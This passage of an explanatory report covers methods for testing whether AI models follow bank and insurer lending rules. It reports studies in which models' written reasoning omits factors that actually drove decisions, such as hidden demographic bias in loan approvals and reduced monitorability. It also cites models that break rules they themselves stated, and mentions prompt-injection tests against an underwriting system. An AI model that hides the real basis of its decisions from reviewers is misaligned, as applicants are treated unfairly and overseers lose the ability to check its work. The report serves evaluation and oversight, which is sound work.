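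With GPT-5.1 as reviewer, the full system's share of runs that failed mainly because of a policy violation fell from 20.6% to 9.2% in retail tasks and from 31.7% to 10.5% in airline tasks. Part of this improvement probably came from the running record. GPT-5.1 also classified the failures, including those of the system it had reviewed, although its labels matched human judgment in 91 of the 100 cases checked. Because GPT-5.1 is much stronger than the Qwen3 models, the results don't separate the benefit of using a different model as critic from the benefit of using a stronger one.

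Removing the reviewer's power to block actions raised the average success rate slightly, to about 55% on the retail tasks and 46.5% on the airline tasks. With blocking allowed, a larger share of the changes that went through were correct. An insurer faces a similar choice when it decides whether a serious flag should stop a recommendation and send the case to a human. Stopping more cases prevents some mistakes but creates needless referrals.

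### When the critic can't tell right from wrong

A critic can perform poorly even when it uses a leading model, as results from programming show. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as reviewers of finished code. Half of the 2,180 items were wrong, and each wrong item had a correct counterpart by the same model. Overall, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

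The Claude, GLM and Kimi reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while the GPT reviewers rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. The errors were hard to catch because each piece of wrong code came from a model that had submitted it as finished. A critic in underwriting also has to catch errors that the first pass missed, but it can often compare the draft with an explicit rule, so it could do much better. A tester can check this by giving the critic pairs of drafts that are identical except for one planted error. A critic that is so lenient it approves both drafts, or so strict it objects to both, doesn't help the firm tell them apart.

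False flags can push a model towards needless declines and take up the underwriter's time. One remedy is to filter the critic's comments before they reach the model. *Opera* (2026), a system for programming agents, does this and finds that weaker critics depend more on the filter. When a model criticised its own work, the filter mostly removed new complaints that the model raised before following up on its previous one. Self-criticism still helped with the filter in place.

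In Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, reliable feedback from outside the model clearly helped agents repair their code. When hidden tests showed that a submission was wrong, the researchers told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to fix the code. The agents then repaired 28% to 60% of the newly failing tests, depending on the model, compared with 8% to 30% when they carried on to the next task without the message. For the two models tested further, telling the agent once which tests had failed worked about as well as repeating the bare message for three rounds. The repairs also raised the share of projects in which something that had worked later broke, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

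A bank can provide this kind of feedback for any rule that a program can check. For the loan at 82% of value, the program can report that the loan exceeds the 80% cap by $200,000 and that the draft names no exception. The model then has a specific fault to fix, and the bank can rerun every coded check on the revision to confirm the fix and catch any new breach. The bank then needs the critic only for rules that require judgement, and it should measure the critic's catch rate on those rules separately.

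## Testing whether the model's written reasoning does the rule-checking

Many current models write out their reasoning before they give a recommendation, but they may not base the recommendation on that reasoning. For example, a model may reach its recommendation some other way and write the line "the loan is 78% of value, under the 80% cap" to go with it. A reviewer who reads that line will assume that the model checked the cap and based its recommendation on the result.

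### Four questions about one loan

Suppose a company asks a bank for $7.8 million against an office building appraised at $10 million. Four rules in the bank's lending policy apply.

| Rule | What the file shows | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Loan at most 80% of value, otherwise refer | 78% | 78%, passes |
| Cash flow at least 1.25 times the loan payments, otherwise decline | $910,000 against $700,000, or 1.3 times | 1.4 times, passes |
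| Appraisal under 12 months old, otherwise refer | Eight months | Eight months, passes |
| No tenant pays more than half the rent, otherwise refer | The largest pays 45% | Nothing |

The model recommends approval, which is correct because the file satisfies all four rules. A test of accuracy or compliance would find nothing wrong, but the reasoning has two faults that could cause a violation on another file. A tester can find them by asking four questions:

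- Did the model consider every applicable rule?
- Was each check right?
- Does the recommendation follow from the checks?
- Did the checks influence the recommendation at all?

The first three have simple formulas:

rule coverage = applicable rules checked in the trace ÷ all applicable rules

check accuracy = checks with the right facts and the right result ÷ all checks in the trace

follow-through rate = recommendations that follow from the written checks ÷ all recommendations with written checks

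For this loan, rule coverage is three out of four and check accuracy is two out of three. The recommendation follows from the checks, since the model marked all three as passes. If the largest tenant had paid 70% of the rent, the same reasoning would have led the model to approve a loan it should have referred.

The first two formulas resemble measures from an older test. *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) gave models the real rules on airline baggage fees, American income tax and basketball transfers, and recorded which rules each answer applied. On the simplest tax problems, Llama 3.1 70B applied 98.9% of the relevant rules and got 83.4% of its applications right, but it calculated the correct tax in 1% of cases. Reasoning errors are harder to detect from a loan recommendation than from a tax total, because one wrong step makes the total wrong but may leave the recommendation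 unchanged, as the wrong figure of 1.4 did here.

Zhou and colleagues also measured precision, the share of applied rules that were relevant. Precision is lower when a model compares the office loan with the cap for undeveloped land.

Newer models still do poorly on such tasks. *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 96 scenarios that each require five rules, some with exceptions or conflicts. The best model earned only about half the available marks. Models often missed relevant rules and misapplied others.

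A model can also pass the first two questions and fail the third. In Cao's airline test, Mistral stated restrictions correctly and then violated them.

### Why a convincing explanation is weak evidence

Some evaluations score how closely a model's explanation resembles an expert's. This is easy to automate, but it doesn't show that the model checked the rules. If the expert writes "At 78% of value, the loan is within the 80% cap" and the model writes "At 82% of value, the loan is within the 80% cap", the sentences are almost identical, but the model's is wrong.

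*HOLogicBench* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models' written reasoning on questions about legal rules and a university's expense policy. The study used a proof program to verify each correct answer and work out the valid routes to it, then compared five models' reasoning with those routes on 500 cases. All five models scored between 75.5% and 76.1% on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, but they carried out only 18% to 27% of the critical steps correctly, according to a judge model. MiniMax-M3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash had similar accuracy, at 69% and 67%, but MiniMax got 27% of the critical steps right and Gemini 18%.

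These low figures partly reflect how little the models wrote. Across the benchmark, the reference reasoning averaged about 6,800 tokens (words or parts of words) and the models' output about 450. A model may have made some checks without writing them down, but an auditor can't inspect those checks.

A correct answer can come with faulty reasoning. GPT-6 Astra reviewed 80 correct answers from four models and found errors in the reasoning behind 12 of them (15%). Humans checked only part of its review, so this figure is a rough estimate.

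### Changing the rule, the file or the reasoning

Reading the trace can answer the first three questions but not the fourth. To find out whether a check influenced the recommendation, a tester has to change something and run the case again. The office loan could go through these versions:

| Change | Right recommendation |
|---|---|
| None | Approve |
| Lower the cap in the policy from 80% to 75% | Refer |
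| Lower the cap from 80% to 79% | Approve |
| Reword "may not exceed 80%" as "must be 80% or less" | Approve |
| Add that the company sponsors a local football club | Approve |
| Replace the model's written check with "83% of value, over the cap" | Refer, or correct the figure openly and approve |

After lowering the cap from 80% to 75%, the tester should check both the recommendation and the trace for a loan at 78%. If the model still writes that the cap is 80% and approves the loan, it may be relying on general knowledge of lending instead of the policy. If it writes that 78% is over the new cap but approves anyway, the trace applies the rule but the recommendation doesn't follow it. If it refers the loan while still writing that 78% is under an 80% cap, something other than the written check changed the recommendation.

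*Jev-Guard* (2026) reports a rule edit that changed one of a model's outputs but not its compliance verdicts. The system uses the model to judge whether an AI agent's actions comply with a written policy. The researchers edited five kinds of rule and tested each edit on six actions whose correct verdict changed and six whose correct verdict stayed the same. The model gave the right verdict both before and after the edit on 21 of the 30 actions that should have changed, and on all 30 that should not. When the researchers cut a data-retention limit from 90 days to 30, the model still labelled all six affected actions "compliant". A separate safety output from the same model changed correctly, so the edit did affect the model.

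A new threshold can also influence the facts a model reports. In *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), a study of code review, the prompt gave models a numerical boundary for rejecting code and asked them to estimate a probability. A Mistral model's estimate equalled the boundary in 37 of 80 cases, but in none of 80 when the prompt omitted the boundary. A bank would face this problem if its rule referred to a chance of default that the model had to estimate. For the office loan, the tester can confirm that the ratio in the trace is still 78%.

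Rewording the rule without changing its meaning tests whether the model responds to the limit or to the wording. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that four model judges responded strongly and correctly when a policy became stricter or more lenient, but some of their verdicts also changed when only the wording changed. A tester who only lowered the limit might therefore mistake a response to the new wording for following the rule.

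Wu and colleagues made two altered versions of each of 250 cases, changing one fact in each version. One change reversed the correct answer, and the other was irrelevant to it. When the models had answered the original case correctly, they also answered 76% to 87% of the reversed versions correctly. The irrelevant change led to a different answer, or none, in 23% to 34% of cases. The models got all three versions right only 38% to 48% of the time.

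If a model changes its recommendation after 25% of irrelevant edits, some of its correct changes probably happened by chance too, so a correct change doesn't prove that the model applied the rule.

**Changing the reasoning.** To test the written check directly (last row of the table), the tester stops the model after its first check, replaces that check with the false one, which gives 83%, and lets the model continue. If the model refers the loan, its recommendation depends on the written check. If it notices the mistake, recalculates 78% and approves, it has checked the file again and the trace still explains the result. If it approves without mentioning the 83%, the written check had no visible effect.

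Han, Lee and Do (2026) ran this kind of test in *RFEval*, using 12 open models and 7,186 problems. They inserted plausible but flawed reasoning that pointed to a wrong answer, and counted only cases where this reasoning contradicted the model's original position. A model counted as faithful if its argument was coherent both with and without the insertion, and if the insertion changed either its later reasoning or its answer. The models failed in 49.7% of cases, usually because they switched positions without explaining why.

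The models were faithful on 70% of legal questions but only 28% of mathematical ones, and individual models' overall rates ranged from 26% to 73%. The legal result is encouraging for rule-checking, although the questions came from a multiple-choice exam. More accurate models were not reliably more faithful. In two model families, reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points compared with earlier versions of the same models.

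The edit itself can distort the result. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that disrupting the format of a model's reasoning changed its behaviour independently of any change in content. It recommends comparing the result with a version that contains neutral filler. *Thought Branches* (2025), by contrast, found that handwritten edits had little effect in tests of whether models would resort to blackmail or whistleblowing, because models often ignored or overwrote them. Alternative sentences generated by the model itself had much larger effects. For the office loan, the tester could therefore have the model write the loan-to-value check many times and insert a version in which it made a mistake.

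It also helps to decide in advance which answer the edit should produce, as *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) does. The false 83% should lead to a referral. If the model declines the loan instead, its recommendation has changed, but not in the way the policy requires.

Banks that use commercial models may not be able to run this test on the reasoning itself because, as Han and colleagues note, such models often have safeguards that prevent outsiders from editing their traces. When Han and colleagues put the flawed reasoning into the conversation instead, the models often treated it as something the user had written. A bank could split the work into two calls, with the first producing a checklist and the second making a recommendation from the file and the checklist. The tester can then edit the checklist to see whether the recommendation changes, but this doesn't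 show what happens in the model's hidden reasoning.

Whether the written reasoning has to influence the recommendation depends on how the bank uses it. If the recommendation changes correctly whenever the rule or the relevant facts change, the bank has good evidence of compliance, even if the reasoning poorly describes how the model reached it. But a poor description is a serious problem if a credit officer approves loans by reading it.

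### Reasons that never reach the page

In December 2024, OpenAI described deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. This gives some reason to expect rule checks in a model's written reasoning, but a model can discuss a rule and still base its decision on something else. Several experiments have tested whether models mention the things that influence their answers.

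In 2025, Anthropic tested how often models report such influences by placing hints to the answer in exam questions. A complete trace would mention any hint that changed the model's answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that the reasoning models mentioned relying on the hint less than 20% of the time.

More recently, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave seven models 2,500 synthetic loan applications and tested which details changed the decision without appearing in the models' stated reasons. A language model proposed details to test and wrote two versions of each application. The researchers flagged a detail if it had a statistically significant effect on approvals and the models cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs that received different decisions.

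Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed. In one pair, the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was the same in both versions, but Claude treated it as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. A reviewer who read only one explanation would have seen an ordinary lending reason.

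Five of the seven models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 points, usually without any mention of this in their written reasoning. Three favoured applicants who appeared proficient in English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points. These effects are small, and about a third of those found across the study's three tasks have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. The models are also from 2025.

Mentioning a detail in the reasoning doesn't show whether it affected the decision either. Grok 4.1 Fast often discussed applicants' demographics, sometimes to call them irrelevant to the loan. The method counted such remarks as disclosure, but a detail can still affect a model's decision after the model calls it irrelevant.

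Researchers also distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader can tell from the trace what is driving a model's behaviour. *Lie to Me* (2026) explains in its review of earlier work that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out key factors. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less monitorable. A bank that relies on reading traces should therefore repeat these tests whenever it changes models.

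### Rules a model states and rules it follows

A tester can also ask the model what its rules are and check whether it follows them. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, did this with four models and 45 categories of potentially harmful requests. Each model first described when it would refuse a request in each category and whether it allowed exceptions. In separate conversations, it then received actual requests, without seeing the rules it had stated. The consistency score is the share of responses that matched the stated rule, averaged over categories:

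consistency = responses that match the rule's prediction ÷ responses for which the rule makes a prediction

| Model | Consistency | Categories with no usable rule |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80.0% | 13 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.4% | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.5% | 0 |

Models most often failed by answering a type of request that their stated policy was to always refuse. DeepSeek's stated policy was to refuse all requests for religious persuasion, but it wrote a post promoting Hinduism when asked. That request is fairly harmless, so the problem may be more with the stated policy than with DeepSeek's behaviour. Asking for precise rules may also have pushed models towards absolute ones.

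o4-mini's high score excludes the 13 categories for which it gave no clear rule. Multiplying its score by the share of categories it did describe gives 56.8%, close to GPT-4.1's 54.5%. The judge that classified the stated rules was DeepSeek-V3.1, which Mittal describes as external to the four models even though it is one of them. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with 86.7% of its classifications.

The audit covers refusals on safety grounds, so its scores don't indicate how often a model would break a lending policy. A bank also has written rules, which Mittal lacked. It can give the model the policy, ask for the cap and the conditions for an exception, and compare the answer with the text. Then it can test the model on loans above and below the cap in new conversations. If the model describes the cap correctly but approves a loan at 82% without an exception, explaining the rule more clearly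 is unlikely to help.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

The bank could instead enforce the cap with a hard gate. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026), a study from the Santander banking group's AI lab, compared written instructions with a system that included such gates. It used 300 synthetic cases for each of four experimental conditions. The cases covered credit approvals, fraud alerts, sanctions, money laundering and concentrations of risk. Llama 3.1 70B had to approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline each case and explain its decision.

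In the first set-up, the model received the policy as text and applied it by itself. The second added eight gates. One gate declined any case with a money-laundering flag and a risk score above 0.7, and another deferred any case whose information was less than 15% complete. Most gates acted before the model received the case, but one could override the model's decision afterwards. The system also rejected very short or repetitive explanations, generated three candidate decisions and chose one, and fixed its random numbers in advance so that the model couldn't exploit them.

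The study concentrates on deferrals, which should tell a human reviewer what is missing and why it matters. A checklist scores each one from 0 to 1 on three qualities. Specificity measures whether it names details of the case, explanation whether it gives a reason for not deciding, and resolution whether it describes what would settle the matter. The two main measures are:

vacuous-deferral rate = deferrals scoring below 0.3 on specificity or explanation ÷ all deferrals

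information score = average of the cube root of (specificity × explanation × resolution)

One deferral from the first set-up referred to "the complexity of the situation" and said additional information might be needed. It scored 0.25, 0.45 and 0.20, which makes it vacuous and gives it an information score of 0.28. The checklist looks for words and features of the text without checking whether the statements are true, so adding any number, even a wrong one, would have raised this deferral's specificity to 0.35 and stopped it from counting as vacuous.

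| Measure, normal conditions | Policy text alone | With gates and other controls |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous deferrals | 27.3% | 7.4% |
| Information score | 0.298 | 0.766 |
| Decisions matching the reference answer | 42.2% | 90.9% |
| Decisions that changed when the case was rephrased | 33.3% | 26.0% |

The improvement in deferrals comes mainly from how they are scored. Gates generate their deferrals from a template that gives the relevant value, the threshold and what would change the result. The study gives each of these deferrals a perfect score on all three qualities without applying the checklist, so the averages rise as gates generate more deferrals, even if the model's own explanations stay the same.

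The model's own deferrals did not improve. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González report that about 41% of those it wrote in the second set-up were vacuous, and they acknowledge that the gates produced the overall gain. The 41% doesn't quite fit their other figures. If every gate deferral scores 1, an average of 0.766 means that the model wrote at least 23% of the deferrals. With an overall vacuous rate of 7.4%, at most about 32% of the model's own deferrals could then be vacuous. Neither 41% nor 32% is good evidence of an improvement on 27.3%, because the model deferred so rarely. The reported uncertainty suggests that the 27.3% represents about three vacuous deferrals out of 11.

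Even the headline fall from 27.3% to 7.4% was not statistically significant under normal conditions (adjusted p = 0.162). When the researchers removed information from the files, the rate fell from 45.3% to 8.8%, which was significant.

The jump in accuracy also needs careful interpretation because the gates use the same variables as the program that produced the reference answers: each case's risk score, regulatory flags and completeness. A gate that declines a high-risk case will often match a reference answer that also depends on high risk, but the match doesn't show that an experienced banker would make the same decision.

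But the gates can't explain the whole increase in accuracy. They decided 32.7% of the cases, so they could have raised accuracy by at most 32.7 percentage points, and it rose by 48.7. At least 16 points must have come from other parts of the system, perhaps the choice among three candidates. The researchers removed individual controls to test their effects on the explanations, but didn't report the effect on accuracy.

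The study's central claim is that good explanations and accurate decisions don't always occur together. When the researchers removed information from the files, the second set-up matched only 38.8% of the reference answers, while its information score rose to 0.852. But the program had set those answers before the information was removed. If a file had originally supported approval, deferring it after its documents were removed counted as an error, even though deferral may have been the right decision. The gates' deferrals received perfect scores. Much of the gap between the two measures therefore results from how the study calculated them.

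The consistency of code is a stronger reason to use hard gates than these averages are. A tester can check a gate the same way as a model, by testing values in small steps around 80%. The tester should also corrupt or remove the appraised value to see whether the gate stops the case or lets it through.

A bank that adds gates should report results separately for cases decided by a gate and cases decided by the model. Otherwise, an increase in cases that trigger a gate could raise the average while the model's reasoning got worse. When a gate overrides the model, the bank should keep the original recommendation and its reasoning trace, because they show which rules the model would have broken without the gate.

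## Calculating the compliance rate and tracking it in live use

After checking a batch of recommendations, a bank has a verdict for every rule in every file. It must then reduce these verdicts to a few figures it can compare between models and from month to month.

### Checks and cases

The simple compliance rate, the share of recommendations with no slip, is a per-case rate. The same verdicts also give a per-check rate, which can look very different:

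per-check rate = applicable rules obeyed ÷ applicable rules checked

Suppose 36 rules apply to every loan file, the same number as on Erste Bank's list, and a model obeys each rule 99.5% of the time. If violations are independent, the chance that a file contains none is 0.995^36, or about 83%. The bank could truthfully report the same model's compliance rate as 99.5% per rule or 83% per file.

In practice the slips are unlikely to be independent, because one misread property value can lead the model to break several rules at once. If a tester checks 1,000 files against 36 rules each, a per-check compliance rate of 99.5% means 180 slips. If each slip is in a different file, 82% of the files have no slips. If the model breaks all 36 rules in five files and none elsewhere, 99.5% of the files have no slips. A tester should publish both the per-check rate and the share of files without slips,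 because neither can be calculated from the other.

Violations of a rule that rarely applies can be hard to see in either total, so the results should also list, for each rule, the number of files it applied to and the number of violations.

The per-check rate must exclude inapplicable rules, as the Erste Bank counts showed. Otherwise a tester could raise the rate by adding rules that don't apply. With 60 violations in 1,200 applicable checks, the rate is 95%, but adding 2,400 inapplicable checks and counting them as obeyed would raise it to 98.3%.

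Files without a clear verdict need their own counts. A model might receive 500 files, give no usable recommendation for ten, and make four recommendations that depend on a rule the firm hasn't settled. If eight of the remaining 486 recommendations contain a slip, the per-case rate is 98.4%. Counting the ten files without a usable recommendation as slips lowers it to 96.4%. Either method is defensible if the tester publishes the counts.

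Neither rate reflects severity, so the results should report serious violations separately. A weighted score can't replace this separate count, because if a serious violation counts ten times as much as a minor one, a model can offset an extra serious violation by avoiding ten minor ones.

### The margin of error on 500 cases

A rate from 500 cases is an estimate, and another 500 cases from the same source would give a slightly different one. A 95% confidence interval shows how large this variation could be. The method behind it produces a range that contains the true rate in about 95% of samples. For rates close to 100%, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

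[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. A simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when p is close to 0 or 1. If a model complies in all 20 cases, the simpler formula gives a range from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

Roy and Singh report intervals for compliance rates with and without their underwriting critic, and label them Wilson intervals. The recalculation below assumes 25 slips for the model alone and eight with the critic, as implied by their reported 68% fall in slips.

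| Set-up | Slips in 500 cases | Wilson interval | Printed interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 25 | 92.7% to 96.6% | 92.8% to 97.2% |
| With critic | 8 | 96.9% to 99.2% | 97.1% to 99.9% |

The printed intervals extend equally far above and below the estimate, which Wilson intervals don't do for rates this high, and the simpler formula doesn't produce them either. Using 98.5% itself instead of 492 out of 500 gives 97.0% to 99.3%, so rounding doesn't explain the mismatch. The difference matters most at the upper end, where 99.9% would mean the system fails to comply in only one of every 1,000 cases, and 99.2% would mean about eight.

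Both versions of the interval account only for chance variation in which cases the tester drew. They don't account for wrong reference answers or for live files being messier than the curated ones.

### Comparing two set-ups on the same cases

Because Roy and Singh ran both set-ups on the same 500 cases, they could use McNemar's test, which weighs the cases that improved against those that got worse:

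test statistic = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b is the number of cases in which only the version with the critic complied, and c is the number in which only the version without it complied. A statistic above 3.84 gives a p-value below 0.05. When b and c add up to fewer than about 25, testers should instead calculate the exact probability, treating each of these cases as a fair coin toss.

The totals of 25 and eight slips give only the difference between b and c, which is 17, so two very different critics could have produced them:

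| | Critic that causes no slips | Critic that causes eight |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions comply | 475 | 467 |
| Only the version with the critic complies (b) | 17 | 25 |
| Only the model alone complies (c) | 0 | 8 |
| Neither complies | 8 | 0 |
| Test statistic | 17.0 | 8.8 |
| 95% interval for the gain, in points | 1.8 to 5.0 | 1.2 to 5.6 |

Either result would be statistically significant, but an insurer should respond to them differently. In the first column, the critic needs to catch more slips. In the second, it has corrected all the original slips and the remaining ones are new, so the insurer might do better to show the critic's comments to the underwriter than to let the model revise its own draft. Roy and Singh don't publish the paired table, so readers can't tell how close their critic comes to either result.

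### When the count is zero

With the critic in place, Roy and Singh observed no major hallucinations, meaning invented statements that could change an underwriting decision, but they warn that some could still occur in wider use. If the true rate were 0.6%, the chance of seeing none in 500 cases would be 0.994^500, or about 5%. Seeing none in 500 cases therefore rules out rates above roughly 0.6% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At a rate of 0.6%, an insurer with 20,000 submissions a year could still have 120 such errors.

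Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this limit. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 cases without a serious error.

The limit is much looser for small tests. Roy and Singh tried 15 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a submission to manipulate the model. All 15 failed, which they treat as proof of robust protection. But attacks that work 18% of the time would also fail 15 times in a row in about one such test out of 20. The version with the critic never suggested an action beyond its authority in 25 tests, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. The model alone did so seven times, so there is good evidence that the critic reduces the problem, but not that it eliminates it.

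### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

These intervals assume that every verdict is right, but a judge model's false flags can outnumber its genuine ones. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations contain a slip, a judge that catches 84% of slips and wrongly flags 8% of compliant recommendations will raise about 95 flags, of which about 17 are genuine. Counting every flag as a slip would give a slip rate of 9.5% instead of 2%.

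Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Applied to a judge, it becomes:

slip rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-positive rate)

Here that is (9.52% − 8%) ÷ (84% − 8%), which recovers the true rate of 2%.

The formula gives an exact result only when the tester knows both error rates precisely. If the judge's false-positive rate were 7%, the same number of flags would imply a slip rate of 3.3%, and if it were 9%, the slip rate would be only 0.7%. At 10%, the formula gives a negative number, because the judge would have raised more flags than were observed even with no slips.

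If the tester had measured the judge's 8% false-positive rate on 200 recommendations known to be compliant, its Wilson interval would run from 5.0% to 12.6%, and the corrected slip rate could be anywhere from zero to 5.7%. Estimating the false-positive rate to within one percentage point would take about 2,800 compliant recommendations. A bank that reports a corrected rate should include the uncertainty from measuring the judge in its interval and state how many human-reviewed cases it used for that measurement.

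When slips are rare, human review of part of the judge's work gives a better estimate. Reviewers could read all 95 flagged files and confirm 17 slips, then read a random 300 of the 905 unflagged files. If they found one slip in that sample, the estimate for all the unflagged files would be about three, making the total about 20, or 2% of all files. The interval would run from about 1.8% to 3.4%, and the reviewers would have read 395 files. This method doesn't depend on error rates from an earlier test, but it assumes that the reviewers are right.

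### Running each case more than once

A model that complied once may not comply the next time it receives the same file. If it has a 95% chance of complying on each run, the chance that four independent runs all comply is 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

The average rate alone doesn't show whether a firm has this problem. One model might have a 95% chance of complying on every case, while another always complies on 95% of cases and never on the rest. Both average 95%, but over four runs the first complies every time on only 81% of cases and the second on 95%. The second model is easier to repair because its failures recur on the same cases, which someone can study. This is why Dsouza and colleagues' insurance benchmark reported both an average and a score that required every attempt to succeed.

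A tester with more than four runs of a case can use all of them to estimate the chance that four runs would all comply. If nine out of ten runs complied, the chance that four picked at random from the ten all complied is (9 × 8 × 7 × 6) ÷ (10 × 9 × 8 × 7), or 60%. Raising 0.9 to the fourth power gives 66%, which overstates the true figure on average.

Repeated runs don't replace additional cases. Running 100 cases five times produces 500 recommendations, but if the model gives the same answer each time, the tester learns nothing about other cases from the last 400. With 95 compliant cases out of 100, the Wilson interval is 88.8% to 97.8%. Entering 475 out of 500 would give 92.7% to 96.6%, which is far too narrow. Roy and Singh limited random variation by setting the temperature, which controls how much word choices vary, to 0.2 for the model and 0 for the critic. But they report only one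 result per case, so their study doesn't show how stable the 98.5% is.

### Auditing live files

A test set becomes less representative as the mix of applicants changes, so the firm also needs to measure compliance on live recommendations. The most dependable method is to draw files at random and have a qualified reviewer decide what the rules required, without seeing what the model recommended. The sample has to include recommendations that nobody questioned. If the firm audits only complaints and claims, it will find few wrongful declines, because declined applicants have no policy to claim on.

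Auditors often want to sample certain groups more heavily, such as declines or cases close to a limit, which is reasonable as long as they weight the results by each group's share of all decisions. An insurer with 9,000 acceptances and 1,000 declines in a month might audit 300 of each and find six slips among the acceptances and 30 among the declines. The raw slip rate is 36 out of 600, or 6%. Since declines make up a tenth of all decisions, the weighted estimate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%, or 2.8%.

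Audits of a realistic size detect only large changes. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the slip rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, a firm would need about 2,300 files from before the change and another 2,300 from after it. A team that reads 200 files a month would take almost a year to get through each group.

Small audits also produce false alarms. With a steady slip rate of 2%, a monthly sample of 200 files will contain four slips on average, but about one month in 20 it will contain eight or more by chance. A firm that tracked 36 rules separately, each with the same one-in-20 chance of a false alarm, would get nearly two false alarms a month. Firms should decide beforehand how many slips will trigger an investigation, and investigate any serious slip, whatever the total.

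### Replaying old cases after a change

Replaying a fixed set of old files is a faster way to check a known change. When the firm changes models but keeps the guideline, the right answers stay the same, so any difference in results comes from the new model or random variation. The paired table is useful here too, because it shows changes that cancel out in the compliance rate. If the new model corrects 12 errors and makes 12 new ones in 300 files, the compliance rate stays the same, but 24 applicants would receive different treatment. Someone should read those 24 files before the firm switches models.

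A guideline change requires new reference answers for some files. If the bank lowers its cap from 80% to 75% of the property's value, loans between those figures now need an exception, but the other answers should stay the same. The officers' original decisions are no longer a guide because they applied the old cap. The tester should report results for affected and unaffected files separately, since a model can adopt the new cap and also become stricter on loans well below it.

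A model's accuracy can change without an announcement. Simpson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's accuracy on insurance rules shifted within a month under the same name, so a firm should replay its files on a schedule as well as after every known update. Changes to the prompt, the search over the manual or the model's access to other tools can also alter the recommendations.

Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a rating agency for insurers, similarly told American insurance regulators in August 2026 that approving a model may not amount to approving the system around it, according to the minutes from NAIC (2026). He cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models performed 59% better on simulated cyberattacks after their computing budget rose tenfold, with no retraining. He also advised insurers to decide in advance which changes call for another review, and noted that it can be hard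 to get a contract that gives them the right to test a vendor's model, or even to hear about important updates.

### Reading the override rate

An override occurs when a human changes or rejects the model's recommendation. Firms can count overrides at almost no cost, but the count depends on the reviewers as well as the model. If every override corrects a slip:

slip rate = overrides ÷ recommendations ÷ reviewers' catch rate

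If reviewers correct 2% of recommendations and catch 40% of slips, the model slips in 5% of cases, and the other 3% reach customers uncorrected. A manager who saw only the 2% correction rate might mistake it for the slip rate.

If the override rate then fell to 1%, the model's slip rate might have dropped to 2.5%. Or reviewers might have started to trust the model and now catch only 20% of the same slips, so 4% get through. Roy and Singh describe this over-reliance as a risk in their own design and recommend periodic audits that compare how often underwriters accept recommendations with how often the recommendations are right. They list the override rate among their measures but don't give a figure for it.

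The firm can measure the catch rate by placing files with known slips in the reviewers' queue and withdrawing them before anyone acts on the decision. If reviewers catch 20 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 40%, with a Wilson interval of 28% to 54%. Dividing a 2% override rate by the ends of that interval gives a slip rate for the model of between 3.7% and 7.2%. The planted slips should be as hard to spot as real ones, because easier ones would inflate the estimated catch rate.

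Underwriters sometimes override a recommendation for reasons other than correcting an error. They may know something that isn't in the file, prefer different terms, or mistakenly turn a compliant recommendation into a breach. If the firm records the reason for each override, and the rule behind it if there was one, it can count only the relevant overrides in the formula. Similarly, a rise in referrals could mean that the model is referring cases unnecessarily, or that applicants are leaving more facts out of their forms.

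### Judge models that score every response

*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) describes GovLLM, an open-source system that uses judge models to monitor compliance in live use. The firm chooses criteria such as data privacy and human oversight, and gives each one a weight, a minimum score and a judge. The system averages the scores, but it stops sending work to a model that falls below the minimum on any one criterion. A high average therefore can't offset a failure on privacy. Keeping serious slips on a separate line serves the same purpose.

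To test the judges, Dussert prepared 49 prompts and responses with four yes-or-no questions about each, and compared the judges' answers with the annotated ones. The four judges were small models that ran on a laptop, so confidential data could stay within the firm. The best, phi4-mini, matched 71.9% of the annotated answers, and Mistral 7B matched 51.5%. None of the four is accurate enough to measure compliance unaided, though larger models have done much better on other tests.

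When Dussert rearranged the four questions, phi4-mini's agreement on data privacy fell from 77.5% to 52.5%, while another judge's rose. Error rates measured with one version of the judge's prompt may therefore be wrong for the next, so a firm that edits the prompt has to measure them again before using them in the Rogan-Gladen correction.

Mistral's scores, by contrast, were identical on every criterion in all three orders. This consistency alone doesn't show that Mistral was reliable, because a judge that gave the same answer to every question regardless of the text would also be consistent. Mistral's written reasons matched its verdicts 92.7% of the time, so a reviewer who checked only that match would have rated it highly.

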